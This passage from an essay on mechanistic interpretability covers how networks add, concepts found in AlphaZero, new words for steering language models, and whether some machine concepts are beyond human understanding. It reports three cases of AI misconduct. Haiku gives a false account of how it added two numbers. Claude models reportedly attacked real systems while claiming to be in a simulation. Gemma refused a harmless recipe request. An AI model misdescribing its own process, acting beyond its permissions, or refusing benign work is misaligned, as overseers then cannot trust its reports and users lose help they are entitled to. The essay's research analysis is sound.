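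With a modulus of 113, one circle is not enough. Neighbouring numbers are only about 3.2° apart, so if the right answer scores 1, the numbers on either side of it score 0.9985. The lead is only about 0.0015, so a small error anywhere in the network's arithmetic could change the result. The network avoids this problem by using several circles at once. On one of them, each step from a number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn instead of 1/113. The researchers call 14 the frequency of that circle. The lead is just as small there, because 113 is prime and every frequency places the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order. But the numbers that score almost as high as the right answer differ from circle to circle. At frequency 14 they are the numbers eight places from the right answer, which score 0.998. At frequency 35 those same numbers score −0.99.

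The main network in the study used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and a number eight places away would score about 1.4. Four other networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

### How the researchers tested the account

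Cynthia Rudin's worry that researchers may pick the explanation they want applies here too, since people who look for waves may find them. Some of the study's evidence is only that a formula fits the network well. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons in its main layer, 433 fairly closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the other 79 don't.

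The interventions are more convincing. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values that the formulas predicted. The network's accuracy did not change, and its loss, a measure of how far its scores are from perfect, rose by only 3%. They then removed from the layer's output the ten components that correspond to the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The loss rose from less than a millionth to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. When they instead kept only those ten components, the loss halved. So the network depends on the components in the explanation, and the rest of the layer's output made its scores slightly worse.

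The explanation also made sense of grokking, a puzzling pattern in how such networks learn. Early in training, a network answers all its training examples correctly but does badly on new ones. Thousands of rounds later, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises, as if it had discovered the method all at once. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network would use, so they could look for them at earlier stages. For about the first 1,400 rounds, the network memorised answers. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric method gradually took shape, although the network's answers to new examples hardly improved. The training procedure, which penalises large weights, then cleared out the memorised answers, and accuracy on new examples jumped.

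### Clocks, pizzas and two kinds of faithfulness

Not every network adds this way, even on the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. They used the name "clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it no longer varied with the input, training produced a method nobody had described before, which they called the "pizza".

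The pizza method also begins with points on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 7 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8. The hours 1 and 3 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, toward 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint somewhere on the line from 2 to 8, and every other sum has its own line. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which line is closest to the midpoint, or which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint falls in.

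The method doesn't work for hours that are opposite each other. The hours 11 and 5 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. Zhong and colleagues found that the networks make up for this by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. One network got 32.8% of the sums right when the researchers left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

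This weakness also distinguishes the two methods. The pizza formula is the clock formula multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so a pizza network's score for the right answer should shrink as the inputs get closer to being opposite. The multiplier is 0.87 for 9 and 7, 0.5 for 10 and 6, and 0 for 11 and 5. The fixed-attention network's scores varied with the difference between the inputs in this way, but the ordinary transformer's did not. With only one circle left in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

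Some of their other networks did neither, and placed the numbers on lines or looping curves instead of circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm that covers the different solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports trigonometric addition in a quite different kind of network, an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of their sum.

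A clock network and a pizza network can't be told apart by their final answers alone. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a given range of inputs. The clock account of a pizza network gets the sums right, so it is behaviourally faithful, at least for the final answers. But it leaves out the midpoint, so it is not explanatorily faithful. In Marr's terms, it identifies the right goal but the wrong algorithm.

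An explanation can be more or less faithful to how a network works. The clock account of Nanda and colleagues' network is highly faithful, but not completely, because 79 neurons don't fit it.

### A procedure that looked unreadable

Someone who sides with Fazi could reply that these are easy cases, because the networks were doing mathematics that mathematicians could already describe. This is partly true, but a description that exists can still be hard to find. Networks also learn modular multiplication, and for some years researchers could not say how. Breaking the activations into waves had worked well for addition, but for multiplication every frequency seemed to matter, which suggested that the networks were using a different and less interpretable algorithm.

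*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the method of analysis. Waves of that kind suit numbers in their usual order, but multiplication has a different natural order. For a modulus of 7, start with 3 and keep multiplying by 3, taking the remainder after dividing by 7 each time. This gives 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which are all the numbers from 1 to 6. A number's place in this list is called its discrete logarithm. To multiply 6 by 5, add their places, 3 and 5, to get 8. The list repeats after six entries, so the eighth place is the same as the second, which holds 2. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 6 × 5 is 30, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, multiplication becomes addition on a clock. When the researchers analysed the activations in that order, a few frequencies stood out, and the neurons fell into clear groups.

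The networks became readable without being changed. An observer who had concluded a few years earlier that no human description fitted them would have been wrong, and the failure of the usual tool would not have revealed the mistake. It would be just as rash to assume that the right rearrangement would make every unreadable network readable. The researchers had a theory of multiplication to suggest where to look, but someone studying how a network grades essays has no such theory.

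### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic alongside many other things, so their methods could be much messier. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

A single neuron in a language model tends to be involved in many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of Haiku, with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, and traced which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. Because the substitute only approximates Haiku, the resulting diagram of influences is a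 hypothesis, which they tested by changing activations in Haiku itself.

For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path calculates the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

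Part of this is familiar, since many people know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, and Haiku has something like a memorised table of one-digit sums. But a person adding on paper then carries the 1 into the tens column. The diagram has no such step, and the rough estimate takes its place.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the two paths were separate by suppressing the features for the rough size of the inputs. This weakened the rest of the rough path but left the last-digit path unchanged. Another test used a prompt with no visible sum. In a list of scientific references, Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, which make 18, the predicted year changed from 1995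 to 1998. That change would have been quite a coincidence if the feature's label were only a plausible story.

The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens. The diagram for the conversation in which it answered 95 contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying.

The method Haiku describes gives the right result for any two numbers, so its reply is a good justification of the answer and is behaviourally faithful. But it is a false account of what happened inside Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right. Nothing in training required the explanation to match how Haiku actually adds. Researchers have also tested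 whether the longer reasoning that models write before they answer is any more reliable.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), working outside Anthropic, began with how language models represent numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they studied how three models with six to eight billion weights, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine quantities describe the models' representation of a number quite well. One grows steadily with the number. The other eight are the coordinates of its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw, so they call the arrangement a generalised helix.

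These circles make sense for numbers in base 10. A position on the circle of 10 gives the last digit, and a position on the circle of 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation works in much the same way, with one cycle for the ones, a slower one for the tens, and so on.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with the helix's nine-quantity description of the right one. If the description contains the information the model uses to add, the score of the right answer should recover. In GPT-J, the actual activations for the right number raised that score by up to 8.34, the helix by up to 7.21, and a polynomial curve of the same size by at most 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the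 result doesn't just come from having nine adjustable quantities.

They also located the main stages of the computation in GPT-J. Attention in the middle layers copies the two helices to the position where the answer will appear. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. They suspect that the model combines the two helices using the trigonometric identities of the clock method, but they say they could not isolate this computation. Their evidence is strong for the circles but indirect for the trigonometry, so the title of their paper slightly overstates what they found. The helix also worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the models may rely on further structure.

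The accounts of how Haiku and GPT-J add are easier to reconcile than they look. Haiku's last-digit path does the same job as GPT-J's circle of 10, and its rough path does the same job as GPT-J's line. Anthropic's researchers think the features they found in Haiku show more and less precise versions of the clock method, though some features, such as those for sums that begin with a 9, don't fit a description in waves. Other researchers say that models add by a collection of rules of thumb and follow no definite algorithm. Part of that disagreement may be about how orderly a procedure must be to count as an algorithm.

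### How far the method reaches

The same study of Haiku included a medical decision, which is closer than arithmetic to what worries people about automated decisions. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which would point to a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. Haiku was using a concept that any obstetrician has. But this was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues report that in a more complicated one Haiku seemed to use many rules of thumb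 at once, some medically sounder than others.

Explanations like these can also reveal failures that ordinary testing misses. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A method that marks the important parts of a picture would highlight the label without explaining why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to predict. Kästner and Crook conclude that people should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by working out what the parts do and how they work together, even though this takes more time and labour than applying a ready-made tool.

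The labour is a serious obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one small network that does one thing. The researchers who studied Haiku estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and write that even there they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic admits in its summary of the research for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

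The failure rate of about three quarters may overstate how much of Haiku's behaviour is beyond human understanding. Some of the failures may come from the substitute network, which reproduces the original imperfectly and leaves its attention unexplained. Others may turn out to be explicable, as modular multiplication did once someone tried the right order. But the successes don't show that the remaining cases can be explained, because researchers publish what they can explain, which is likely to be whatever is closest to ideas they already have. Nobody can currently state the procedure for most of what a language model does.

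Three years after the clock was described, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that methods for explaining models still lag behind the models' abilities, and that the gap may widen as models grow. They also list false confidence from partial or mistaken explanations as a risk of this research.

Researchers now differ about what to aim for. Some still pursue what Barez and colleagues call the ambitious programme, which seeks a complete account of a network's mechanisms. It depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. Others have turned to a pragmatic programme, in which they look inside a model for whatever helps with a particular safety task and judge the result by its performance on a measurable proxy for that task. By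 this standard, a detector that reads a model's activations and raises an alarm before a dangerous answer would be a success even if nobody could say how the model had arrived at the answer. Pragmatic work could therefore make models safer without helping to establish whether the models' procedures can be explained in human terms.

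## Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

Researchers could explain how networks add partly because mathematicians already knew how to add angles. But a network might rely on a distinction that no person has drawn. A machine concept is any distinction that a network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Some researchers think that machine concepts may differ from ours but that we may still be able to learn them.

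Been Kim, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. H contains what people know and the concepts they use, and M contains the same for machines. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both have, and M − H is what only machines have. If people learn a concept from M − H, it moves into the overlap, but an alien concept would stay outside H however hard anyone tried to learn it. Kim and her colleagues offer move 37 as an example of M − H. Fan Hui saw the point of the move within seconds, though, so only the pattern that led AlphaGo to it could still belong in M − H.

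### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, so any human chess concepts in its network did not come from human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such concepts with probes in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results to predict something about the position, such as how safe a king is.

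The researchers needed concepts with exact definitions. They took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and piece mobility, and wrote 116 more themselves. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. Probes on the trained network recovered many of the concepts, at least in part, while probes on the raw input or on an untrained network generally did badly. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for the first 32,000 of the network's million training steps and then rose quickly.

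McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of who would win using only the difference in pieces between the two sides. The weights in their formula settled close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation. Still, AlphaZero developed something close to several human concepts on its own, which counts against Fazi's argument that relies on humans and machines lacking common experience.

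The match was incomplete. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from AlphaZero's activations, and so did its measure of material in the later layers. AlphaZero's opening play also developed differently from that of humans. In recorded games before 1800, nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. The entropy of first moves, a standard measure of their variety, rose from 0.33 to 1.87 bits for humans and fell from 4.32 to 2.86 bits for AlphaZero.

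One group of mismatches had a plausible explanation. Twelve of the worst errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score were too favourable to White, and in all 12 positions White could capture Black's queen. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero's network looks a move or so ahead, which Stockfish leaves to a separate part of the program. But when they used an algorithm to find patterns in the activations without telling it what to look for, most of the patterns in the later layers, where one would look for M − H, remained unexplained.

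### The search for concepts that people lack

A machine may beat every human by calculating further, without having any concept that humans lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for new concepts directly and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They started from AlphaZero's search, which compares many possible continuations of a game and prefers one. They assumed that it prefers that line because the line contains more of some concept than the rejected lines do, or less of one it is avoiding. They also assumed that the concept corresponds to a list of weights on the activations, as in a probe. If v is that list, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and a rejected line, then at every step t

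v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a layer has three activations. The preferred line produces (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 1), and the rejected line produces (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 1, 2). The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 against 3 and then 4 against 1, so the second activation alone separates the lines. The real layers had up to 16,384 activations. Among all the lists that satisfied the condition, the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. No step in this procedure needs a human label.

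Many of the resulting candidates were familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. In the cases they show, it learned much more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

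To test for novelty, the researchers fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. In the main layer they searched, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those for human games in 7,857, although the positions themselves varied about equally. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games described it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

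The filters limit what the experiment can show. The teachability filter removes any concept that a network can't learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw the concepts most likely to be hard to teach. The novelty filter measures which positions people reach, but a grandmaster might fully understand a plan and rarely get to play it.

### What four grandmasters learned

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint of the study, thanks the four players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each has held a world championship title of some kind. The players first chose a move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

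| Player | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.) They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

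Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error indicates how far chance is likely to have moved an average, and the reported figure looks too small. No set of whole-number changes with 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses could have that average and a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. That still suggests more than luck, but the researchers call the study only a proof of concept.

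The lack of a control group is a more serious problem than the small sample. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. They could have checked by showing other players AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then giving them the same final test, as they did with the student network.

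The players' comments show that they understood many of the individual moves. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king. In one line, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing AlphaZero's choice, the grandmaster called the move to g5 "clever" and correctly explained what it provoked.

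It is less clear that anyone could say what the concept was. In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn from in front of its own king. The researchers describe the concept loosely, as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends, and admit that what the examples have in common may not be obvious. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four positions to solving two of four. That improvement is too small to show whether the player learned to recognise something without being able to state it, as people often do, or learned only to take odd-looking moves more seriously.

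Schut and colleagues note that players already knew the individual ideas in these plans and were surprised by how AlphaZero combined them. They suspect that it weighs the usual considerations differently. It gives less weight to the value of its pieces, switches more readily from one side of the board to the other, and doesn't favor quick wins because nothing in its training rewarded speed. If so, this part of M − H is close to H, so people can learn it more easily, but their doing so is weak evidence that they could learn concepts further from H.

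The experiment also used only ordinary chess, as *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out. The same paper describes a different network that plays at grandmaster level but falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Some apparently general concepts in chess networks may therefore depend on familiar arrangements. Outsiders can't easily check this for AlphaZero, because DeepMind keeps its code and games private.

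### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples without being given names for the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that in general people and machines will need new words. They assume that the two have different concepts, even where the concepts look alike. For example, a network's distinction between positive and negative film reviews probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet noticed.

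They think new words would also help with two other problems. The first is that explanations are often at the wrong level of abstraction. A full list of a network's operations is too detailed to use, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict much. Words that survive in a language tend to be general enough to be useful and specific enough to be informative. The second is confirmation bias. Researchers who call part of a network its "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks sentiment as people understand it, while an unfamiliar label would remind them that they still have to find out what it tracks.

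Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word-piece it reads as a list of numbers called an embedding, which training normally adjusts along with the rest of the model. They keep the rest of the model fixed and train only the new word's embedding. Each training example has a request containing the word, an answer to prefer and an answer to avoid. Training adjusts the embedding to make the preferred answers more likely, so the word comes to stand for whatever distinguishes them from the answers to avoid. The model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

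They tried this on Gemma, a small language model from Google. Gemma never complied on their test questions when they asked for answers of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, but it complied much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request. They trained another word to stand for variety and asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds a given number within 10 tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even in 100 tries. With the word, its guesses varied far more and it was much more likely to find the number.

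Both of these words convey a human concept to the machine. Only the last experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers from 1 to 5 and trained a word on the contrast between its highest and lowest scores. Requests for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense produced answers that Gemma scored 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not good in this sense, Gemma refused on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. This makes sense because refusals were often the answers it scored lowest, but the researchers could have seen that from the scores without the word.

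### Models that describe the new words

A follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked the models themselves what such words mean. The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers, then asked a newer Gemma model about each word. The model had never seen a description of the words. When asked about the word for wrong answers, it described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

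A description like this could be a lucky guess, so the researchers replaced the word with it in new requests and measured the effect. On average, the trained words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples. Longer descriptions closed 83%, and the first one-word synonym Gemma gave closed only 25%. Another model wrote the longer descriptions from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, and they may sometimes have reflected Gemma's writing style rather than the content of its replies.

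Some synonyms worked even though no person would have chosen them. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to produce one-sentence answers. When they prompted it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

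### Whether new words are necessary

One objection to the proposal is that we already have all the words we need, since people often describe new things by combining old words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but say the description could be long and cumbersome. They ask us to imagine having to describe a house every time we mentioned one, without being able to form words like "houseboat".

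That is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't show that we need them. If every machine concept can be described in words we already know, our existing vocabulary is enough to understand AI, and a new word is an abbreviation. The 83% result also suggests that ordinary English is mostly enough, at least for simple concepts. The argument for new words would be stronger where no description is available and people have to learn from examples, as Kuhn thought students must with "phlogiston".

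Other critics expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself as models grow, because larger models already write and program more like people do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that models still react drastically to changes in a prompt that mean nothing to us, and that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, since by definition they can do things that we can't. The first point is sound, but the second doesn't follow, because a system can have superhuman abilities without having new concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any person without using a single idea that we lack. The critics' argument is no stronger, because machines could come to share more of our concepts while also gaining more that we lack. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks do converge on similar concepts.

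### Using a word and grasping what it means

People can use a word to steer a model without knowing what the model associates with it. For example, anyone can now ask Gemma for "a lack answer" and get a short one. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) examines the use of new words for steering.

A description that works may still be wrong about the word's meaning. For the "wrong answers" word, the longer description had a stronger effect than the word itself, 127% of the gap compared with 103%. But it consisted of instructions to give random words, misspellings and cut-off sentences. Nobody would learn from it that a confident false statement in perfect English is also a wrong answer.

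The clearest case is a word that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained to mean "more probable according to Gemini", a property of text that people don't normally notice. When a request contained this word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers gave it five examples instead. So a person can use the word to ask for a quality they couldn't recognise in the answer.

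To grasp a concept, a person must be able to apply it to new cases without the machine's help. The grandmasters' final test required this, so despite its flaws, it is better evidence of learning than any success with prompts. The new words could be tested the same way. People could study pairs of answers, see which one Gemini assigns a higher probability, and then try to pick the more probable answer in new pairs. Neither study of new words reports testing people this way.

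## Whether some machine concepts stay out of human reach

The AlphaZero study discarded every concept that a student network failed to learn from examples, so it was unlikely to find one that people can never learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such concepts alien, defining them as concepts that play a causal role in a model's computation and that people cannot understand even with effort, translation or good explanations.

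A network has alien concepts if there is some part of its procedure that nobody could ever state, not just one that nobody can state yet. A distinction that no person could grasp would not count as alien if it made no difference to what the network did, since nobody would need it to explain the network's behaviour.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a strong and a weak form of the opposite view, which they call explanatory optimism. The strong principle holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", so one important concept that people couldn't understand would refute it. The weak principle holds that people can understand most of it, which allows for a few such concepts as long as they account for only a small share of what the network does. Both principles allow people plenty of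 time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both principles as conjectures. They don't argue for either one, and they leave proof or refutation to others. But they think a good argument against the weak principle should make interpretability researchers consider changing direction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base the idea of a complexity class on an analogy with computers, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps, in the same way, some intelligences can understand any other intelligence of their class. But the analogy isn't enough to support the principle, because people could carry out all of a network's arithmetic on paper without understanding it. The strong principle is also hard to test until someone defines the classes, because a defender could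 answer any counterexample by putting the system in a higher class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make that definition the first task for future work.

### Representations with no human counterpart

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. It calls representations of such distinctions xeno-representations. It sets aside the weaker senses in which people often call AI systems alien, such as having unusual abilities or goals, or ideas that people were unlikely to think of (such as move 37), because people may still be able to describe all of these.

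Researchers can't start by looking for something they have no concept of, so Pierucci and colleagues separate two tasks. Designation means saying which representation is under study, for example by giving its coordinates or a procedure for finding it. Interpretation means saying in human terms what the representation distinguishes. Biologists studying sperm whales are in roughly this position. They can tell apart patterns of rhythm, tempo and ornamentation in the whales' calls, but they don't know what much of it is for.

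A candidate for a xeno-representation has to pass three tests:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined set of contexts.
2. Altering it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, although the structure itself is stable.

The second test needs controls. A random change of the same size should not have the same effect, and researchers should measure the effect on data they did not use to find the candidate. Correlation alone is not enough. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which units found by a common interpretability tool tracked recognisable features of the input but had little influence on the network's computation.

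The result of the third test, however, depends as much on the methods used as on the network. Networks that do modular multiplication could have passed it for years, although the discrete logarithm, the concept that eventually explained them, had been part of mathematics for two centuries. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. They also hope that people will eventually understand some xeno-representations, so a xeno-representation may just be a concept nobody can state yet rather than an alien one.

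The paper reports no confirmed case of a xeno-representation. It mentions incidents in 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems while writing that they were in a simulation, but it explicitly declines to treat these as evidence of one. Its examples are hypothetical. In one, researchers gradually steer a model from its representation of love to its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the two are lists of numbers z_A and z_B, the points between them are

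z(α) = (1 − α)z_A + αz_B

for α between 0 and 1. Halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 4), for instance, is (1, 2). Such a point exists between any two lists of the same length, so its existence means nothing by itself. Pierucci and colleagues say as much, and add that it would matter only if the model used the point in some consistent way. Nobody has shown that a model does.

Another example is a feature that activates for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture in which the object that first catches the eye turns out to be background. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all five, but Pierucci and colleagues imagine that the model's distinction is more precise. If so, people could study more cases and learn to sort new ones, as students do with phlogiston.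 Any attempt to describe an incomprehensible concept would have this problem, because a concept that can be described is at least partly comprehensible. The paper's examples therefore aren't evidence that incomprehensible concepts exist.

### What researchers look for

Pierucci and colleagues think that interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts partly because they look for them. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so somebody must already have the concept. Network Dissection compares units with a fixed list of concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. Even when a method finds features without labels, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can label the results. The published findings are therefore not a fair sample of what networks represent. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's puzzle about why we have seen no extraterrestrials. One possible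 answer to that puzzle is that we have been looking in the wrong places.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that methods that seem to need no human input still rely on assumptions about how a network stores concepts. The tools that break a model's activations into features usually assume that only a few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the network stores a distinction in some other way, these tools may miss it or split it into pieces that make no sense separately.

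This criticism seems right, and it applies to some of the best evidence that people can understand networks. McGrath and colleagues found king safety in AlphaZero because they had a formula for it. But a biased search that finds no xeno-representations is not evidence that they exist. At most, it suggests where to look, such as the unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers or the prompts for which Anthropic's researchers got no satisfying insight into Haiku.

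### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the possible distinctions among a network's internal states outnumber all possible descriptions. A description, whether in English, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. One could list all such strings from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order, so that each has a numbered place. Mathematicians call a collection that can be listed this way countable.

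A state is the full set of activations at some point in the network. Pierucci and colleagues treat activations as continuous quantities, so there are infinitely many states. A property is any set of states. All the states whose third activation is above 0.5 form one such set, and so does a random scatter of states.

Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that nobody can list all these properties. Suppose somebody claims that their numbered list of descriptions covers every one. Take an endless series of different states and construct a new property as follows. State 1 has the new property only if it lacks the property in description 1, state 2 has it only if it lacks the property in description 2, and so on. The new property differs from the one in description 1 over state 1, from the one in description 2 over state 2, and from every other property on the list in the same way. So it isn't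 on the list. (The recipe just given is not on it either, because it refers to what all the descriptions mean, which takes a richer language. That language would have a list of its own, and the argument would apply again.)

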